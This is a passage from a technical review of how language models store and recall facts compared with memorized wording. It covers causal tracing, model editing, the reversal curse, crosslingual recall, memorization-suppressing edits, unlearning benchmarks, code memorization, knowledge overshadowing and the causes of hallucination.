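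At layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits in this model, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. ROME worked well in nearly every layer tested. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing was hardly more useful when the aim was to erase or strengthen a fact.

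Meng and colleagues saw a match between tracing and editing because they compared averages over many facts, and on average both favour the early and middle layers. Hase and colleagues looked at each fact separately. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some do, so an edit in one layer can override information from another. Tracing might still correctly locate the information, but a successful edit in a layer is weak evidence that the original fact was stored there.

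The choice of method can also affect where a fact appears to be stored. Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, note that earlier studies had placed facts in lower, middle and final layers. They tested four methods on models in which they had forced memorization into known layers. Replacing or retraining layers nearly always identified the right ones, but a gradient-based method ranked a correct layer first only a little over 60% of the time. The models had memorized wrong labels for texts rather than facts, so these results are evidence about the methods and don't show where facts are stored.

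### Several weak contributions

The three-step account suggests that the model finds the one correct attribute and outputs it. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found something less tidy in Pythia 2.8B. For a prompt such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", four kinds of component each raised the score of "Italy", and most of them couldn't have produced the answer alone:

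- Subject heads attend to "The Colosseum" and favour things associated with it, such as Italy and Rome.
- Relation heads attend to "country of" and favour many countries, whatever the subject.
- Mixed heads attend to both.
- Feed-forward layers raise the scores of many countries.

Suppose the subject adds 2 to the scores of "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation adds 2 to the scores of "Italy" and "Spain". Neither contribution alone favors "Italy" over both alternatives, but together they give it a score of 4 while the others have 2, which makes it $e^2$ (about seven) times as probable as either.

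The subject heads respond even when their output is irrelevant to the prompt. For example, one raised the score of "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". This explains why wrong attributes of the subject and wrong countries both appear among the model's top guesses. It also explains how a model could get the type of answer right without knowing the answer. If the subject's contribution is weak, the relation can still favour years after "opened to carts in" without favouring 1847 in particular.

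Hase and colleagues found that a strong edit to one component can outweigh the rest, which is less surprising if several components contribute to an answer. Chughtai and colleagues used a small set of handwritten prompts that the model could already answer well. They found similar mechanisms in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other sizes of Pythia, but studied those models only briefly.

### Different model families

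Nearly all of this work used GPT-style models from 2019 to 2023. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tracing and blocking experiments on 17 models with up to 14 billion weights. In the GPT models and most of Meta's LLaMA models, early feed-forward layers had the largest effect on factual recall. In Alibaba's Qwen models, early attention layers mattered more. DeepSeek models built on Qwen mostly behaved like Qwen, and one built on LLaMA behaved like LLaMA.

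There were exceptions, such as LLaMA 3.2 3B, in which blocking early attention did the most harm. The tests also gave conflicting results. In one, the researchers restored a state but kept a chosen layer's output corrupted, to see how much of the recovery depended on that layer. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, doing this to the most important attention layer reduced the recovery by only 8%, compared with 84% for the most important feed-forward layer. Choe and colleagues argue that information can get around a blocked attention layer by other routes, so this test underestimates the importance of attention. They may be right, but the 84% reduction shows that Qwen still depends on its feed-forward layers.

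They could not find the cause. They could not predict which pattern a model would show from its feed-forward layer size, the number and type of its attention heads, its tokenizer or its vocabulary size. These models may well share the steps of enrichment and extraction, but the component that does most of the enrichment differs between them.

### What frees a fact from its wording

Researchers can't tell whether a model trained on web text extracted a fact from a source or saw the same question in training. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing 100,000 people. A six-sentence biography gave each person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, in a fixed order. One began, "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned them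 on questions about half the people and asked the same questions about the other half.

With one biography per person, the models memorized the text almost perfectly but answered few of the questions. A model with 682 million weights did no better after seeing each biography 1,350 times. Varying the text made a much bigger difference:

| Training text for each person | Questions answered correctly |
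|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7% |
| Five biographies in different words, same order | 41% |
| One set of sentences, in five different orders | 70% |
| Five biographies in different words and orders | 96.6% |

New wording helped less than a new order of sentences. To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read each attribute from the model's internal state at different points in the biography. When the model had trained on only one biography per person, a classifier could identify the employer about 2% of the time until the position just before the text named it, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently learned that someone with this birth date, city, university and major worked at this company, but had not linked the company to the person's name. After training on five varied biographies per person, classifiers could read all six attributes almost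 perfectly from the state just after the name.

Birth dates, the exception among the single biographies, support this explanation. Models answered 33% of the questions about them, far more than for any other attribute, and only the birth date always came right after the name.

A model that had seen only one version of the Ostrey sentence might therefore be able to recite "9 May 1847" after "opened to carts on" and still fail when asked when the bridge opened. The failure came from what these models had learned to use as a cue. Nothing in them had been damaged, although the failure could look like the loss of a separate store of facts.

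A model doesn't always need varied text about a fact to answer questions about it. When some people's biographies came in several versions, the model also answered more questions correctly about people with only one. With one biography per person, including questions about half the people in the original training, instead of adding them afterwards, raised accuracy for the other half to 86.6%. A large model trained on the web has seen many kinds of text about many subjects, so it could do better on a rare fact than the 9.7% suggests.

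The biographies are also much more regular than real text. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) defends using them, citing earlier evidence that small models trained on them store and use facts in much the same way as large models. The exact percentages probably don't apply to a commercial model, but the need for varied cues is more likely to apply.

### Facts that work in one direction

A model may recall a fact from a paraphrased prompt but fail when the prompt reverses the order in which it learned the fact's parts. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". When prompted with the description, the model supplied the right name 96.7% of the time for facts it had learned with the description first. For facts it had learned with the name first, it never did, and the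 right name was no more probable than a random one.

Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, all in the same order. The paraphrases let the model use the facts to answer new questions, but only in the direction it was trained on. This is likely because ordinary training teaches a model to predict later tokens from earlier ones. It learns to produce "Uriah Hawthorne" after the title, but nothing teaches it to produce the title after the name. Editing shows the same asymmetry, since Meng and colleagues needed a separate edit for each direction of a fact.

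The result was less extreme with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When the researchers then asked for the child of each parent it had named, it succeeded 33% of the time, even though they counted one correct answer in ten tries as a success. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son. Using only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent favours the child-to-parent direction, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training data. Models can answer in both directions when the fact is in the prompt.

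A fair test also needs a question that the original fact answers. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns against simply swapping the two ends of a statement. "What opened in 1847?" is not a fair reversal of the Ostrey fact, because many other things opened that year.

Changing the training method greatly improves performance on reversals. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which also greatly improved results on reversals.

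More recent work suggests that these methods teach the model a second association and don't make the first one reversible. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied models trained to predict hidden words from the text on both sides. The models could reverse a fact only if training had explicitly required them to predict the entity that answers the reversed question. The two directions appeared to be stored separately inside the models, with little sign of a shared representation. So a model that answers correctly in both directions may have learned two associations, and a model could learn one of them correctly and the other incorrectly.

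### The same fact in another language

Translating a question changes nearly every word but keeps the meaning, so it is a demanding test of whether a model stores a fact independently of its wording. Current models still fail this test fairly often. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested everyday knowledge in six languages and found that larger models were more accurate overall, but the accuracy of several models with more than 20 billion weights still varied noticeably between languages. Models trained specifically for French, German or Italian often did at least as well in that language as in English.

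A model that fails to recall a fact in one language may still have stored it. According to *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025), a model turns a non-English question into concepts that resemble English ones, finds the answer in that form, and then converts the answer into the language of the reply. Recall became more consistent when the researchers brought the internal representations of a name in different languages closer together. *PolyFact* (2026) cites evidence that recall can fail between the question and the shared concept, or between the concept and the right word in the target language.

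If a model stores a fact apart from any one wording, it should sometimes be able to recover the fact by switching languages partway through. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) tested this by having models move between languages while working out an answer. Recall improved. With the best-reported strategy, answers also agreed across languages 6 percentage points more often than the gain in accuracy alone would explain. The models' weights therefore already held at least some of the facts that the models had failed to give in one language.

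## Whether wording and facts can be separated in a model

Allen-Zhu and Li's models could recite a biography almost perfectly and still fail questions about the person. But they had never learned to retrieve the facts from the person's name, so their failure doesn't show that wording and facts are stored separately. A more direct test is to try to damage one ability without the other in a model that has both.

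### What a dissociation can show

In a single dissociation, an intervention impairs one ability and spares another. If a damaged model can no longer recite the Ostrey sentence but still gives 1847 when asked about the bridge, this may just be because reciting is harder, as the arithmetic for hypothesis (b) showed.

In a double dissociation, one intervention impairs reciting more than recalling facts, and another does the reverse. Difficulty alone can't explain both results, since reciting would have to be the harder task in one case and the easier one in the other. The two abilities must therefore depend on different parts of the model, or on the same parts to different degrees.

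Because of the second possibility, even a double dissociation doesn't prove that there are two stores. For example, a model could use the same two layers for everything it writes. Reciting might need the first layer at 90% of its normal strength and the second at 50%, and answering might need the reverse. Weakening the first layer to 70% would then stop only recitation, and weakening the second to 70% would stop only answers, even though both tasks use both layers. In 1995 the psychologist David Plaut described a similar result in a neural network that linked written words to meanings. Damage to one set of connections impaired abstract words more, and severe damage to another set impaired concrete words more, although the network used both sets for all words.

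### Fact sheets and varied documents

Kirchenbauer and colleagues built FictionalQA to test whether the conditions that make a model memorize a text also teach it the facts. They had GPT-4o invent 100 events and write a fact sheet for each, listing people, places, times and reasons. GPT-4o then wrote 15 documents from each sheet in five styles, including news articles, social media feeds and corporate manuals. It also wrote 7,500 questions. The researchers removed duplicates and any question GPT-4o could answer without the documents, which left 3,036.

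Llama and Gemma models continued training on a mixture of 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web text. With 50% or 100% fiction, the models memorized the documents from the start, with no period of more general learning. Some models trained on the documents and others on the fact sheets.

When the models trained on the documents, their error on unseen documents about the same events fell at first, then rose as they memorized the training text. Their accuracy on multiple-choice questions improved during the first 500 training steps, which was fewer than five passes through the documents and well before the strongest models could complete all of them word for word.

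For models trained on the fact sheets, the error on the training text fell almost to zero, but the error on unseen sheets started rising almost immediately. These models improved least on the questions, even though a fact sheet states its facts more plainly than a news article. So memorizing a text almost perfectly was not enough to make its facts usable.

The comparison has a serious confound. There were only 66 fact sheets, compared with about 1,000 documents, and fiction always made up 5% of the training mixture, so each sheet appeared roughly 15 times as often as each document. Variety, repetition and format all changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

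It is also doubtful how many facts the documents taught. In one version, the researchers left a third of the events out of training altogether and tested Llama 3.1 8B on both groups:

| Questions about | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents | 31.9% | 45.3% |
| Events left out of training | 30.5% | 43.4% |

The gains were 13.4 and 12.9 points, so only about half a point was specific to events the model had read about, and most of the gain can't have come from learning the particular facts. The fiction did cause the gain, since a model that trained only on web text didn't improve.

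The model may have learned what an answer in this dataset looks like. For a question about who discovered the "Waterfall Whisper phenomenon", the options were "tie", "Western and Eastern", "acoustic engineering and psychological principles" and "Thomas Bright". "Western and Eastern" was an option in nearly a third of the questions, and the model had previously ranked it first in more than a quarter of those it newly answered correctly.

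The models also showed some sign of learning facts, since accuracy rose further when the training documents covered every event than when they covered only two-thirds. Kirchenbauer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the models learned mainly from general patterns in the fiction. The fact sheets may have done badly partly because a bulleted list teaches a model little about the style of the questions.

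### Deleting directions that few texts use

Merullo and colleagues edited a model that could already recite text and answer questions, and their edit is the main evidence for hypothesis (c). To make it, they ranked directions in the model's weights by curvature, which is how sharply the prediction error rises as the weights move along a direction.

For a single memorized passage, some directions have very high curvature, because a small change along them ruins the recitation. These directions differ from passage to passage, so ranking directions by their average curvature puts the ones that serve a single passage near the bottom. For example, a direction with a curvature of 100 for one passage in a million and zero for the rest has an average of 0.0001, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for every passage has an average of 1.

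Computing the curvature exactly would take far too long for a large model, so they used an approximation. They ran about 20 million tokens through the model and, for each weight matrix $W$ they studied, recorded its inputs $a$ and the gradients $g$ at its outputs. They then averaged these into two matrices:

$$A = \mathbb{E}[a a^{\top}], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[g g^{\top}].$$

The main directions of $A$, written $v_j$ with strengths $\mu_j$, are common patterns in the inputs. The main directions of $G$, written $u_i$ with strengths $\lambda_i$, are the changes in output that affect predictions most. Any weight matrix is a sum of terms that each connect one input direction to one output direction:

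$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^{\top}, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^{\top} W v_j, \qquad \text{curvature of term } (i,j) \approx \lambda_i \mu_j .$$

The edit keeps terms in descending order of curvature until they make up 60% of the total curvature, and sets the rest to zero. For example, with output strengths of 3 and 1 and input strengths of 4 and 1, the four terms have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1. The first makes up 60% of the total of 20, so the edit would keep only that term.

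Before editing anything, they checked whether memorized text really does use the low-ranking directions more. In layer 22 of OLMo-2 7B, the lowest half of the directions responded 23% more strongly to memorized text than to other text. The top tenth responded 26% more strongly to the other text. They then edited layers 23 to 25, with these results:

| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
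| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Factual questions, answered from the weights | 74–86% |
| Factual questions, with the source in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

A few sample outputs show the damage. In one arithmetic problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. It could still continue the Preamble to the US Constitution, which many texts quote. Given the opening of the first Harry Potter book, it continued "Privet Drive, London, were proud to say that they". "London" isn't in the book's sentence, and the Dursleys don't live there.

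Such near-quotes were uncommon, however. After the edit, the model reproduced 3.4% of the memorized web passages exactly and 8.8% with at least three-quarters accuracy, including the exact ones. Most of the others differed much more from the original.

### Whether the edit favours a graded account

The order of the tasks might partly reflect how many tokens each one requires. The web passages were 48 tokens long, and 3.4% survived. If every token had the same independent chance of surviving the edit, that chance would be

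$$0.034^{1/48} \approx 0.93 .$$

A two-token answer would then survive about 87% of the time, close to the result for the factual questions. So uniform damage could explain the gap between these passages and the facts.

Two other results are harder to explain that way. The researchers also tested historical quotations in which the model had to supply only the last eight tokens. A survival rate of 0.93 per token would leave about 57% of the quotations intact, but only 16% survived. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the edit lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 64.8% when the model answered from its weights, but only from 76.0% to 72.0% when the relevant Wikipedia page was in the prompt. The answers were the same kind of short phrase in both cases, so length can't explain why the edit harmed recall from weights more than reading.

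It didn't separate wording from facts, though, because factual recall also fell, most of all for relations that are probably rare in training text. Arithmetic fell even further, although it is neither quotation nor knowledge about the world. A graded account can explain all of these results if exact calculation also depends on directions that few texts use.

Merullo and colleagues are cautious about that explanation, noting that a low-ranking direction might belong to precise machinery for a difficult task and have little to do with memorization. Their evidence about rare facts is also indirect. They compared 26 kinds of relation, not individual facts, and ranked them by a proxy for frequency taken from an earlier OLMo model with different training data. The most impaired relation was between companies and their chief executives, who change over time. Conflicting names in the training text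 could have made those memories weak, however often the companies appeared.

Someone who thinks wording and facts are stored separately could also reply that the edit damaged both stores, but the wording store more. To test this, researchers would need to look for the other half of a double dissociation, an edit that removes well-known facts but leaves recitation intact. Reversing the curvature edit probably wouldn't work, because deleting the high-ranking directions would remove what the model needs to produce any text.

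### Suppressing recitation more selectively

For comparison, Merullo and colleagues tried an earlier method, BalancedSubnet, which uses a list of memorized passages to learn which individual weights to switch off. It cut recitation of similar web passages to 6.0%, while accuracy on TriviaQA fell only from 78.0% to 76.6%. This looks like a much cleaner single dissociation than the curvature edit, but it didn't extend to the historical quotations, and the model could still complete 60% of them.

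The edited model's output also makes the result less impressive. When given the opening of a memorized passage, the model mostly produced nonsense, such as the word "measure" repeated. It sometimes did this with ordinary prompts too, including "The opposite of up is". Its reported score on a test of simple factual relations fell from 74.9 to 0.27, which is either a real collapse in performance or a mix-up of units. BalancedSubnet may have trained the model to produce nonsense after a memorized opening without removing the wording that follows.

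A model can fail to recite a passage even when it retains much of the information behind it. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro removed 374 of the 1,024 attention heads in Pythia 6.9B. The number of passages it recited from 32-token openings fell from 20,000 to 3,500, while its perplexity on ordinary text improved slightly. In Pythia 2.8B, pruning reduced the average gap between the scores of the two most likely tokens from 8.79 to 3.60 on memorized text but barely changed it on other text. A gap of 3.60 still makes the first token about 37 times as probable as the second, but the smaller margin made the pruned model more likely to choose a wrong token somewhere in a long passage.

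Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, bypassed attention in chosen blocks of Pythia and GPT-Neo models and left the feed-forward parts in place. Attention in the later blocks mattered most for recitation, while attention in the earlier blocks mattered more for general ability. However, bypassing attention may only keep stored wording from reaching the output, without erasing it.

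Other methods target one passage at a time. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, changed what selected feed-forward neurons add to the model's internal state, so that the neurons no longer favoured a particular memorized token. They tested this on 634 passages that OLMo-7B could continue for 20 tokens, restoring the original weights after each passage. With up to five changes per passage, the model still reproduced 14.5% of the passages under greedy decoding, and 24.5% in at least one of 21 attempts using several decoding methods. Scores on general tests, including one of factual questions, changed by less than 0.4 points.

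Recitation therefore dropped sharply, while factual knowledge in general hardly changed. But the edits also disrupted 19.3% of the predictions tested in other contexts that called for the same tokens. If an edit stopped the model from writing "1847" in the Ostrey sentence, it might also stop the model from writing it in answer to a question about the bridge. The model has to produce the date whether it is quoting or paraphrasing a sentence that contains it, even if it stores the quotation and the paraphrase differently.

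Side effects also built up. After edits for 100 passages, accuracy on the factual questions was 15.3 points lower on average, and the damage to ordinary prediction varied greatly with the order of the edits. An older method called REVS, which makes many more changes per passage, lowered accuracy on the same questions by less than one point. However, 26% of the passages were still recoverable after REVS, compared with 3.7% after the newer method. Hakimi and colleagues claim only to suppress the passages, not to remove the information behind them.

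### Testing the wording and the facts of the same text

Most of these studies compare passages from one source with facts from another. A model might lose the Ostrey sentence and keep its knowledge of capital cities, but researchers could infer little from that about whether it still knows when the bridge opened. To find out, they have to test recall of wording and facts on the same documents.

*MUSE* (2024) is a benchmark for unlearning, which tries to make a model forget part of its training data. It scores wording and knowledge separately, for news articles and for books. The news articles come from the BBC and date from after August 2023, so Llama 2 7B can't have seen them in its original training. *Unilogit* (2025) explains that one copy of the model trains on 3,554 passages to forget and 3,555 to retain, while a comparison copy trains only on the passages to retain. The comparison copy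 shows how well a model can do on the forgotten articles by guessing.

For the wording score, the model $f$ receives the first $l$ tokens of each passage $x$ in the forget set $D_f$ and continues it. *Replay What Matters* (2026) gives the formula:

$$\text{VerbMem} = \frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{x \in D_f} \text{ROUGE-L}\bigl(f(x_{[:l]}),\, x_{[l+1:]}\bigr).$$

ROUGE-L measures how many words two texts share in the same order. The knowledge score uses a similar measure to compare the model's answers with the correct ones.

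The wording score can be high even when the quote is not exact. Suppose the prompt is "The Ostrey Bridge opened to carts on" and the model continues with the near-quote. Of the 17 remaining words, 16 are right, so the wording score is 0.94. If the model also answers "1849" when asked for the year, its knowledge score for that question is zero. A near-quote can therefore score well on wording and fail on knowledge, and a single combined score would hide this difference.

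The knowledge questions aren't a pure test of gist either. The benchmark prompts GPT-4 to write questions whose answers are short phrases copied exactly from the text. In fuzzy-trace terms, an exact name or number is verbatim information.

Low scores can also be misleading. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) points out that a model that can no longer write anything sensible scores zero on both wording and knowledge, just like one that has selectively forgotten. The paper's own method, which changes the model's internal values while it runs, produced a wording score of 10.6 and a knowledge score of 0.5 in one test. A fluent continuation shares some words with almost any article on the same subject, so these scores don't show that the model remembered the text after losing the facts.

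Unlearning methods usually aim to lower both the wording score and the knowledge score. A better test of whether wording and facts are stored separately would suppress only the wording and then check the knowledge score on the same articles, or do the reverse.

### Stories and characters

CopyBench, a benchmark that Tong Chen, Akari Asai and colleagues published in 2024, measures both literal copying of fiction and non-literal copying, in which a model reuses a book's events and characters in new wording. Literal copying rose from 0.2% in Llama 3 8B to 10.5% in the 70B version, while non-literal copying grew much less steeply. Methods that block copying as the model writes mainly reduced literal copying. This difference in behaviour reveals little about storage, because a filter that looks for matching strings will miss a copied plot however the model remembers it.

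In *Beyond Math*, Jiang and Ferraro (2024) borrowed the terms "verbatim" and "gist" from fuzzy-trace theory to describe styles of recall, but they make no claim about mechanisms. They asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 to identify the speakers in television dialogue. Telling the models to recall the names directly made almost no difference to accuracy, while telling them to work from relationships, events and personality lowered it by roughly 10%.

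They then replaced the characters' names with names from another culture, for example changing Sheldon and Amy to Jie Zhang and Xiaoling Wang. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78.2% to 32.0%, and the other two models lost about 30 points each. People's accuracy on the altered material changed by no more than 2.2 points. On a test of characters' personalities in novels, GPT-4o lost only four points.

Jiang and Ferraro take this as evidence that the models relied on verbatim memory of the scripts. But a name like Sheldon is a cue for facts about the character as well as for lines in the script, so a model that remembered only the gist of the show would probably also do worse when the name is replaced. The result does show that the models relied heavily on memory for a task that is supposed to test understanding.

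### Code with the same function and different text

Computer code allows a more precise test, because two programs can share very little text and still do the same thing. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, gave models the opening of a function from their training data and compared the rest of the function with what the models wrote. To compare behaviour, an AI coding agent ran both versions on about ten different inputs. The researchers counted a function as functionally memorized if it met three conditions:

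- The model's version behaved like the original on at least 80% of the inputs.
- Its text was not a close match.
- An earlier version of the model, from before the training stage that included this code, did not produce a function that behaved the same way.

In one case, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. OLMo 3 32B wrote a completely restructured function that gave the same output on 80% of the inputs, while the earlier version of the model matched on none.

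Across four models and five programming languages, between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met all three conditions. A similar comparison with the earlier models found that between 0.3% and 1.0% were memorized nearly word for word. The two groups overlapped little. In OLMo 3 32B, a text comparison missed 92% of the functions that the behaviour test flagged, and 67% of the functions that the text comparison flagged did not behave like the originals. Some of these shared only comments or standard phrases with the originals, but code can also closely resemble its source and give the wrong result, much as a near-quote can get a fact wrong.

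Meeus and colleagues also counted how often similar code appeared in the training data. For Python, the averages were:

| Model's output | Copies with similar text | Versions with similar meaning but different text |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the original text | 4.76 | 54.66 |
| Same behaviour, different text | 0.89 | 83.17 |
| Neither | 0.22 | 13.78 |

In a statistical model that included both counts, the number of copies with similar text was the main predictor of textual copying, and the number of differently worded versions had no significant effect on it. Functional copying depended mostly on the number of differently worded versions. This pattern held in all five languages.

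This is closer to a double dissociation than any result of the damage experiments, but it concerns the training data associated with each kind of copying, not the parts of the model that do the copying. The evidence is also only correlational. The comparison models had less training overall, so some apparent memorization could be a general improvement in programming ability.

A single predictive system could produce the same pattern. If the training data includes the same function many times, every copy makes the same sequence of tokens more probable, and greedy decoding will tend to follow it. If the data instead includes 80 rewritten versions, they make different variable names and code arrangements more probable, but the function does the same thing in every version. The model may then write a version that behaves the same way but matches none of them word for word.

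## How a near-quote comes to contain a wrong fact

A model can write a fluent sentence with a wrong year through ordinary text generation. It draws each token from a set of probabilities, and it is often least certain about names, dates and numbers because the surrounding words do little to predict them. It therefore gives some probability to other names and numbers, and may pick one of those instead.

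### A sentence with three uncertain tokens

Suppose the invented history of Ostrey also contains this invented sentence:

> The first keeper of the bridge was Harker, who collected 312 tolls before the great flood of 1848.

If each word, number and punctuation mark is one token, the sentence has 20. Suppose that a model, given the correct text up to each point, assigns a probability of 0.5 to "Harker", 0.6 to "312", 0.4 to "1848" and 0.99 to each of the other 17 tokens. The average probability of the right token is

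$$\frac{17 \times 0.99 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.4}{20} \approx 0.92,$$

so about 92% of the tokens should come out right. The probability of the whole sentence is

$$0.99^{17} \times 0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 \approx 0.10 .$$

A model that samples its output would therefore quote the sentence exactly about one time in ten. It would get all 17 ordinary tokens right 84% of the time. If a wrong fact had no effect on the tokens after it, 74% of the outputs would have every ordinary token correct but contain at least one wrong fact.

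With greedy decoding, the model would always write "312", since no rival could have a higher probability. It would never write "1848" if one other year had a probability of 0.45. Getting the same answer every time is therefore only weak evidence that the answer is correct.

A wrong token also changes the probabilities of the tokens after it. Suppose the model writes "Fenn" instead of "Harker", and another passage in the training text describes a keeper called Fenn, who collected 540 tolls before a flood in 1829. After "Harker", the probability of getting both remaining facts right is 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%. After "Fenn", the probability of "312" might fall to 0.2 and that of "1848" to 0.1, which leaves a 2% chance of getting both right. The probabilities of words like "tolls before the great flood of" would hardly change. One early mistake can therefore lead the model to include more facts from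 the wrong passage while the rest of the wording stays nearly the same.

A wrong name can leave the rest of a memorized passage intact if the later tokens depend on other cues. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Pythia gave the original ending of the Dursley sentence even when the prompt called the family Slytherin.

### What competes at a fact token

In the Ostrey example, several years could have a high probability after "the great flood of":

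- 1848, if the model has memorized the sentence well enough.
- 1847, because the bridge opened in that year. Chughtai and colleagues found attention heads that raise the score of anything associated with a subject, even when it doesn't fit the question.
- Whichever year follows "the great flood of" most often in the training text as a whole.

A model can also get a name wrong by giving a common completion. *OWL* (2025) tested recall of passages from world literature by hiding a character's name and asking models to fill it in. One of its error categories is a wrong name specific to the culture of the passage's language.

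Similar passages can also be confused with each other. *Muslim* (2026), a report on an Arabic voice assistant, found that 16.5% of the Quran's 6,236 verses begin with the same four words as another verse once the spelling is standardized. Those four words alone are not enough to identify the verse. The assistant's verse-matching search also failed in two test cases because a single wrong word had turned one verse into an exact match for another.

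Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, measured this kind of competition. They used pairs of statements that share most of their words, such as "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day", and made one kind more common in training. Overshadowing occurs when the model gives the common answer to the rare prompt, for example by continuing "Happy Groundhog" with "Year". If HR is how often this happens, and RR is how often the model gives the common answer where it is correct, the relative hallucination rate is

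$$R = \frac{\mathrm{HR}}{\mathrm{RR}} .$$

A model that completes 90% of the common prompts correctly but gives the same answer to 36% of the rare ones has an $R$ of 0.4.

They trained models from scratch on artificial sequences that contained no errors, and changed one factor at a time. The rate rose with the logarithm of each factor:

$$R(P)=\alpha\log\frac{P}{P_c},\qquad R(L)=\beta\log\frac{L}{L_c},\qquad R(S)=\gamma\log\frac{S}{S_c}.$$

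$P$ is the number of common statements for each rare one, and $S$ is the size of the model. $L$ is the length of the prompt divided by the length of the part that distinguishes the rare statement from the common one. The other symbols are constants. Each tenfold increase in $P$ adds the same amount to $R$.

$L$ is especially relevant to quotations because they often combine a long stretch of standard wording with a short distinguishing detail. If many local histories contain "The … Bridge opened to carts on", those six tokens are shared. Only "Ostrey", at perhaps two tokens, identifies the right date, so $L$ is 8/2, or 4.

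The curves from the artificial data had an average relative error of 8.0% when predicting the rates in models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences. The curves can't hold indefinitely, since a rate can't keep rising. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can yet measure precisely how common a piece of knowledge is in real training text.

They found more overshadowing in larger models, but *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites earlier work in which larger models correctly answered more questions about rare facts. Both findings can be true if a larger model knows more rare facts overall but gives the common answer more often when two prompts are nearly identical. The law is therefore not evidence that larger models misquote more.

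The same study found such cases in large commercial models. When asked who wrote the paper "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures", DeepSeek-V3 named Kaplan, who wrote a better-known paper on scaling laws. Qwen gave Yoshua Bengio as a famous African researcher in machine learning, apparently because "machine learning" influenced the answer more than "African" did.

To correct such errors, Zhang and colleagues removed the neglected word from the prompt and compared the model's predictions with and without it. They then subtracted one from the other:

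$$\text{score}(y) = \log p(y \mid \text{full prompt}) - \log p(y \mid \text{prompt without the word}).$$

An answer that is just as probable without "African" gets a low score. Scoring answers this way raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy on questions about times from 41.4% to 65.0%. In another test, which asked for a well-known proverb with an unusual last word, accuracy rose from 28.8% to 41.9%. The correction added no knowledge to the model, so the model had often already given the right answer some probability but output a different one.

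A single attention head can sometimes determine whether a model answers with a memorized fact or a conflicting one from the prompt. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave Pythia 1.4B a false capital in the prompt, such as London for Poland. When they applied a negative scaling factor to one head that favoured memorized capitals, the model gave the false capital 88% of the time and the memorized one 4%. The real capital may still have been in the weights even when the model didn't name it.

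### Why a model guesses

Competition explains which wrong year a model might write, but not why it writes a year instead of "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual way of grading models discourages abstaining. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model assigns 1848 a 40% probability of being right, guessing has an expected score of 0.4 points and abstaining scores nothing. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would have an expected score of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and abstaining would be better. They recommend changing the scoring of the main tests instead of adding new tests for hallucination.

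They also prove that some errors should arise before any grading, even if the training text contains no mistakes. Suppose a researcher uses a model's probabilities to sort statements into valid and invalid ones, starting from an equal mix of both. If the model misclassifies a share $\mathrm{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ of them, then its own rate of false output has a lower bound:

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|} - \delta .$$

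Here $|\mathcal V|$ and $|\mathcal E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements, and $\delta$ measures the model's miscalibration, which they argue is small after the first stage of training. For birthdays the model never learned, sorting is little better than chance, so the first term is close to 1. There are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so the second term is tiny. A model that states such a birthday will therefore nearly always be wrong.

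The proof also covers facts that occur only once in training. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The opening date of a minor bridge is the same sort of fact, because no general pattern would help a model work it out.

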